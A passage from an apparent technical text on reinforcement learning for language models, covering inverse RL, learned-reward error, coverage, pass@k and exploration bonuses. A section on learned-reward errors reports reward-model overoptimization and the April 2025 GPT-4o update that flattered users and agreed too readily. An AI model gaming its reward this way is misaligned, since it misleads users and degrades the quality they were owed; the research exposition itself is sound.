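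Chen, Jia and colleagues use the same remedy to extend their method from totals to comparisons. In each round, the learner compares H episodes with episodes of the reference policy. The bound is the same as for totals, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how sharply people tell good episodes from bad ones.

### Learning from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour optimal. There is always more than one. A reward of zero for every action makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

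Other ambiguities matter more. Suppose a person steers the office robot to pick up the letter, carry it to the office and hand it over. One reward function consistent with this demonstration gives a reward of 1 for the delivery. Another gives 0.5 for the pickup and 0.5 for the delivery. Both make the same behaviour optimal, so more demonstrations in the same office won't show which one is right. If someone then locks the office door, the first function gives the robot no reason to touch the letter. Under the second, the robot still takes the letter out of the mailbox and keeps it, so the user can't find it.

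Demonstrators who make occasional mistakes reveal more, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how bad it is. Suppose a person picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α describes how careless the person is. If the learner knows α, the frequencies reveal the differences between the Q-values in each state, but not their level. One can add any number Φₕ(s) to all the Q-values of state s at step h, and the person's behaviour stays the same. By the Bellman equations, the corresponding reward is

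r(s, a) + Φₕ(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Φₕ₊₁(s′),

with Φ equal to 0 after the last step. Every choice of Φ gives a reward that fits the demonstrations equally well. These rewards also agree on which policy is best, but only as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. If the learner uses one of them in a changed environment, as with the locked door, it may get different behaviour.

The method also depends on how the learner models the demonstrator. If the learner assumes the demonstrator is careful, it will interpret habits and mistakes as preferences.

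### Errors in a learned reward

A learned reward is most accurate on the kind of behaviour that people have judged. Training a policy on this reward changes the policy's behaviour, often towards cases that nobody has judged.

The inequality behind L1-Coverage shows how much this can matter. For any policy π and any nonnegative function g that never exceeds B,

average of g under π ≤ 2 · √(Ψ(p) · average of g² under p) + Ψ(p) · c · B.

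Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the behaviour people judged. In the example with three pairs, if that behaviour came from both policies, Ψ is about 1.5 and the average error under any mixture of the two is at most about 0.26. If it came from policy A alone, Ψ is about 50 and the limit rises to about 1.9. That exceeds the reward's whole range, so the inequality guarantees nothing about policy B.

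Optimization makes the problem worse because it favors answers whose learned reward is too high. Suppose an answer's true quality and the error in its learned reward are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a program generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, that reward averages about 3.5 but the true quality averages only about 1.8, so about half of the apparent gain is error.

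Here the true quality at least goes up, but it can fall if the reward model's error grows as behaviour moves away from the cases people judged. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 150 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and a policy trained on it will then produce 1,000-word answers that no reader wanted.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A fixed reward model stood in for human judges, so the researchers could compute the "true" score of any answer. They trained other reward models on its judgements and then optimized language models against them. The true score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. More comparisons and larger reward models led to better results.

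In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because the update combined several changes, the incident is weaker evidence about the cause than the controlled experiment.

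The standard protection is the penalty for straying from a reference policy. With weight β, the best policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference policy. A large β keeps the policy near behaviour that people have judged but limits how much it can improve. A small β amplifies errors. If β = 0.5 and the learned reward of one answer is too high by 2, the policy gives this answer e⁴, or about 55, times too much weight.

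A learner can also account for its uncertainty about the reward, and how it should do so depends on whether people can still judge new answers. The monograph by Chen and colleagues describes value-incentivized preference optimization, which handles both cases by changing one sign. The method fits the reward to people's comparisons of answers and adds a term for how much the best policy under that reward would gain over a reference policy. If people can judge more answers, the method favours reward functions with a large gain, so the policy produces answers whose reward is uncertain and people's judgements correct the reward. If the comparisons are fixed, it favours reward functions with a small gain, so the policy avoids answers that look good only because nobody has judged anything like them.

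## Language models as a case of exponentially many states

The last section treated a language model's answer as a single action that people judge as a whole. But the model writes one token at a time, and each token is a decision. Writing an answer is therefore a decision process with more states than any learner could visit, yet reinforcement learning has become a standard way to train language models.

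### Writing as a decision process

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, match the parts of a Markov decision process to writing:

- **State.** The prompt and the text so far.
- **Action.** The next token.
- **Transition.** The chosen token joins the end of the text.
- **Horizon.** The largest number of tokens an answer may have.
- **Reward.** Usually 0 until the answer ends, then a single score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
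- **Policy.** The language model itself, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers, and every partial answer is also a state. Real tasks are often longer. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that a conversation can run to more than 10,000 tokens, while the best-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning, in Go and StarCraft, took 250 to 3,000 decisions.

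The transitions are deterministic, and the learner knows in advance what text results from appending a token. It can also return to any unfinished text and continue from there. If a program checks the answers and always returns the same result for the same answer, one check is enough to determine an answer's reward.

The remaining difficulty is the number of samples needed to find a good answer. The possible texts form a tree like the one in the password problem. If the policy class contains every policy, coverability is again as large as the number of leaves.

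A model that chose tokens at random would almost never write a correct proof. But reinforcement learning starts from a base model that has learned from a large body of text which tokens tend to follow others. The base model may already write a correct proof once in a hundred tries.

### How many tries a good answer takes

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

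1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per try | 8 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 25% | 90% | 99.99% | about 84 |
| 0.48% | 4% | 27% | 71% | about 620 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 2.5% | about 30,000 |

The number of tries needed is roughly 3/p, so an answer that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tries.

Rare success is a problem because many training methods learn only from differences in reward. GRPO, a variant of PPO that is popular for training models to reason, samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the question has no effect on training, as Cai,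 Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. When each answer has a 0.48% chance of being right, all eight are wrong in 96% of groups.

### Base-model coverage

Base-model coverage is how much probability the base model already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by comparing the base model π_ref with the best policy π*. "Best" here means the highest expected reward after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the base model, the penalty for straying described in the last section. The measure is

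C_base = the largest π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over all prompts x and answers y.

A small C_base means good coverage. If the best policy gives an answer half the time and the base model gives it once in 2,000 tries, the ratio is 1,000. C_base is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one. The penalty keeps C_base below exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000.

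The largest ratio alone leaves out much information, so Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile. For each N, it gives the share of answers from a good source, such as the model's training text, that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the source is. They prove that drawing about N answers from the model and keeping the best one works well exactly when this share is small. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

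Developers usually judge a base model by how well it predicts the next token, but this can be misleading. Suppose model A makes every good answer 8 times too rare, while model B gets 90% of them exactly right and makes the other 10% a billion times too rare. The KL divergence from the source, which is the average logarithm of the ratio, is about 2.1 for both. With a few dozen tries, model A can find nearly every good answer, but model B will never find a tenth of them. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a puzzle about graphs, the KL divergence improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did when the models had many tries.

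### Paying in rewards or in computing

Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of answers that the model has to generate from the number that somebody has to score. Scoring is expensive if it requires an expert or a long computation.

Most training methods explore passively, drawing answers from the current policy and scoring them all. In the worst case, they must score at least about as many answers as the smaller of C_base and exp(R_max/β). Active exploration looks for informative answers and can avoid this requirement. If the reward is linear in d known features of an answer, the XPO algorithm needs only about d²/ε² scored answers, however poor the coverage. But nobody knows how to carry out its training step efficiently.

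The learner can still need a lot of computation when one hidden answer earns a high reward and the base model rarely gives it. It can guess settings of the policy's weights until one favours that answer, which takes exponentially many guesses when d is large. Or it can draw from the base model until the answer appears, which takes about C_base draws. Foster and colleagues prove that any learner that can access the model only by drawing answers from it faces this choice, unless it scores a constant fraction of all possible answers.

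Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, pays for coverage only in computing:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model and requests scores only for pairs whose features differ in a way that the scored pairs so far tell it little about.
2. It fits a reward function to the scores.
3. It draws more answers from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward, ignoring estimates that rest on too little data.
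4. It scores the answers it kept, refits the reward function and repeats the last two steps.

For d = 10, R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, training takes about 10,000 scored answers regardless of coverage, leaving out constants and logarithms. But the model has to generate about 10¹⁰ × C_base answers, so the result shows what is possible rather than giving a practical method. Drawing one answer from the finished policy also takes about C_base draws from the base model.

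Adding a bonus to the training objective, as XPO does, can't match this in general. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about how hard logical puzzles are to solve, that no method that explores only with policies from its own class can be efficient in both the number of scores it needs and the computing it uses.

A learner can do much better by working token by token. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, the best policy is twice as likely as the base model to choose the right token. Over the whole answer, these ratios multiply to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A learner that returns to unfinished answers and explores from there needs a number of samples polynomial in the per-token ratio of 2 instead of the whole-answer ratio of 10³⁰. This guarantee requires the best policy to have the same simple form at every token as the policies in the class. All of these guarantees cover policies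 with fixed features and adjustable weights, which corresponds to a language model with every layer frozen except the last.

### Pass-or-fail rewards and partial credit

Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded language models for writing a specific 14-word film quote and measured how often each model wrote it, using 10,000 samples, before and after training. One reward was sparse (pass-or-fail), with a small deduction for extra words. The other was dense, giving partial credit based on how many single-character edits separated the text from the quote.

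| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |

The models differ in size and in what they learned beforehand, so the table alone doesn't show that the starting chance made the difference. A second comparison comes closer to showing this because it keeps the model the same. Before the reward training, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of each model on a mixture of quotes, 20% of which were the target. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting chance from 0.48% to 14%, and the sparse reward then raised it to 98.7%. Qwen3-8B's starting chance rose from 0% to 43%, and the sparse reward then raised it to 100%. Other copies, trained to avoid the quote, started at 0% and stayed there under both rewards.

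Because the dense reward gives partial credit, a text with one wrong letter earns about 0.985, and a model gains little by fixing the letter. The fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-1.7B reproduced the quote without errors less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

The second experiment used a competition problem, which asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). One factor gives 67 pairs and the other gives 51, and both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. For the dense reward, a larger language model checked each attempt for five milestones, such as finding the right relations between x and y and subtracting the repeated pair. Later milestones earned more, and attempts that went in circles lost credit. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested each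 on 128 attempts:

| Version of the model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| fine-tuned on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| trained to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rough arithmetic suggests why the milestones helped. If the five steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed about 52% of the time, because 0.52⁵ is about 3.9%. The dense reward can give credit for these steps, while the sparse reward gives credit only for the rare attempts that get everything right. The third version also learned from the milestones, with its average dense reward rising to about 0.6, although it never gave the right answer.

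These toy experiments used one quote and one problem, and the models were trained and tested on the same task. The dense reward relied on people who already knew the solution. The experiments show that partial credit can overcome a low initial chance of success, but they don't show that anyone can write such a reward for an unsolved problem or that the skill carries over to other problems.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

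Training with a pass-or-fail reward may add no new abilities if the reward can strengthen only answers that the model already gives. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute by arguing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens. They compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

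The trained models did better with a single try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In another run, training raised single-try success from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries.

Training can raise a model's average single-try score while lowering its average chance of solving a problem within many tries. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of its tries and problem B on 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average single-try score rises from 5.5% to 45%. But within 256 tries, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model almost certainly solves A and never solves B, so average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

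In mathematics, a model can also reach the right number by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with many tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in one set. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was properly reasoned. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

Several later tests support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. In *What Broke & Why*, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 tries and the trained model solved 19, so the author cancelled a longer training run. Clay and colleagues also trained models with random rewards on 100 maths questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B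 improved. A random reward contains no information about the right answers, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. The same training cut OLMo 3's score on school maths problems from 86% to about 32%.

A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, all of which already wrote out long reasoning, and split each change in score into three parts:

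- **Finishing** is the part that comes from completing the answer within the limit.
- **Reliability** is the part that comes from being right more often in completed answers.
- **Reach** is the part that comes from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. With enough tokens, most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably. Solving problems that had been out of reach before training never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, about five still counted as such after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

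There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled what a model was trained on before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level when the earlier training had covered the task only lightly and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard. Standard maths and programming tests do not meet the first condition, which may explain why researchers who use them see no new abilities.

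Cai and colleagues also raised the share of problems that models could solve given many tries. They sorted problems by how many tries a model needed, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, and then trained it with GRPO. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But the teacher supplied solutions that the model hadn't found, and Yue and colleagues had already shown that learning from a stronger model's solutions expands what a model can solve. The result shows that a small amount of outside help may be enough, but it doesn't show that rewards alone are.

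The sides also disagree about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so almost no answer is impossible. An ability is "new" only relative to some number of tries, and 256 is a convenient choice. Clay and colleagues present their dense-reward results as a counterexample to Yue and colleagues. But a model that solves a problem on 3.9% of its tries has a 99.4% chance of solving it within 128, so by the pass@k measure it could already solve the problem. Where a model never produced the quote in 10,000 samples, the dense reward failed too. Partial credit clearly made training more efficient, but these experiments don't show that it enabled a model to solve problems it couldn't already solve given many tries.

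The main open question is the effect of longer training. *What Broke & Why* did not test ProRL, a recipe that trains for more steps on more varied tasks, and others have reported that it expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang included a ProRL model and found that, at the token limit used in its training, its entire gain in physics came from finishing more of its answers. All of these comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger models trained for much longer.

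### Exploration bonuses for language models

If training strengthens only what the model samples, one remedy is to make it sample more widely. The simplest way is to raise the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Yue and colleagues raised it until a trained model's output was as random as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

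Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, reward answers that differ from others in meaning. Inside a language model, a list of numbers called the hidden state describes the text at each token. The method averages these lists over an answer to get a vector v and gives the answer the bonus

b = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v, with Σ = λI + the sum of v vᵀ over all answers in the group,

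where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. Suppose three answers have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 0.1. The two identical answers each get 1/2.1, or about 0.48, and the different one gets 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A bonus of this kind works much like a visit count, but it treats similar answers as repeats even if their wording differs. It also gives the learner a signal when every answer in a group is wrong, although the signal favours unusual answers and not necessarily better ones.

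The researchers first tested the idea without training. The model generated a large pool of answers, the method picked a varied subset, and a program checked only that subset. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this improved the efficiency of checking by more than 50% on four sets of problems. The strongest models almost always benefited, while the weakest gained nothing or got worse, perhaps because their hidden states describe answers less well. The method reduces the number of checks, but the model still has to write the whole pool. Foster and colleagues analyse this trade-off in theory. The method suits tasks where checking is expensive. In a test with protein sequences, it found a plausible one after 6.7 checks on average instead of 240. A structure-prediction program did the checking in place of laboratory work.

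The researchers then added the bonus to the reward in GRPO and trained a model with 7 billion parameters. On 30 competition problems from 2024, it solved as many within 80 tries as a model trained with plain GRPO solved within 256. With many tries, the plain GRPO model did worse than the base model, as Yue and colleagues would predict, while the model trained with the bonus matched or beat the base model. The answers from the model trained with the bonus were also less likely under the base model. A simpler method, which gives correct answers a larger reward if they are unlikely, did slightly better up to 64 tries and worse beyond that.

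The proof that training bonuses can't be efficient in general concerns the worst case, so these gains don't contradict it. But the evidence is limited, since the training experiments used one model and three sets of maths problems.

### Agents that use tools and talk to people

So far, only the model has added text to the state. When it searches the web, runs a program or talks to a customer, the next state also contains the reply, which the model doesn't control. Clay and colleagues note that transitions in a conversation depend on how the person responds, and they exclude such settings from their experiments.

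The learner then loses much of what made text easier than other environments. It doesn't know the transitions and has to sample them. A good plan can fail because a website was down, so one failure no longer rules out a plan. Telling a plan that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time takes hundreds of tries, as with the coins. The learner may also be unable to go back to an earlier state, which methods that explore from unfinished answers need to do. It can restore a copy of a software project, but it can't undo a message that a customer has read.

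Learning to plan for repeated tries also takes more samples. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that gets K tries and keeps the best result. With a generative model, learning a near-optimal policy takes K times as many transitions as in the ordinary problem, or about KSAH⁴/ε² if transitions differ from step to step. The extra factor comes from rare successes. If an action succeeds with a probability p near 1/K, changing p by ε/K changes the chance of at least one success in K tries by an amount proportional to ε. The learner must therefore estimate p to within about ε/K. Each sample's outcome has a variance of about 1/K, so this takes about (1/K)/(ε/K)² = K/ε² samples. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 samples when K = 1 and 10,000 when K = 100. The bound assumes a table of states, so for an agent that reads text it shows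 only how the number of samples grows with K.

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, independent tries are also not the best use of K attempts. Suppose an agent has two tries. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 90%, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 with probability 25%. If the agent uses each action once, the better of its two results averages 0.588. If it instead tries the safe action first, then takes the risky one if the first try succeeded and repeats the safe one otherwise, the average rises to 0.608. The best policy therefore depends on earlier tries as well as the current state. Poiani and colleagues prove that the agent needs to remember only two extra numbers, the best total from earlier tries and the running total of the current one.
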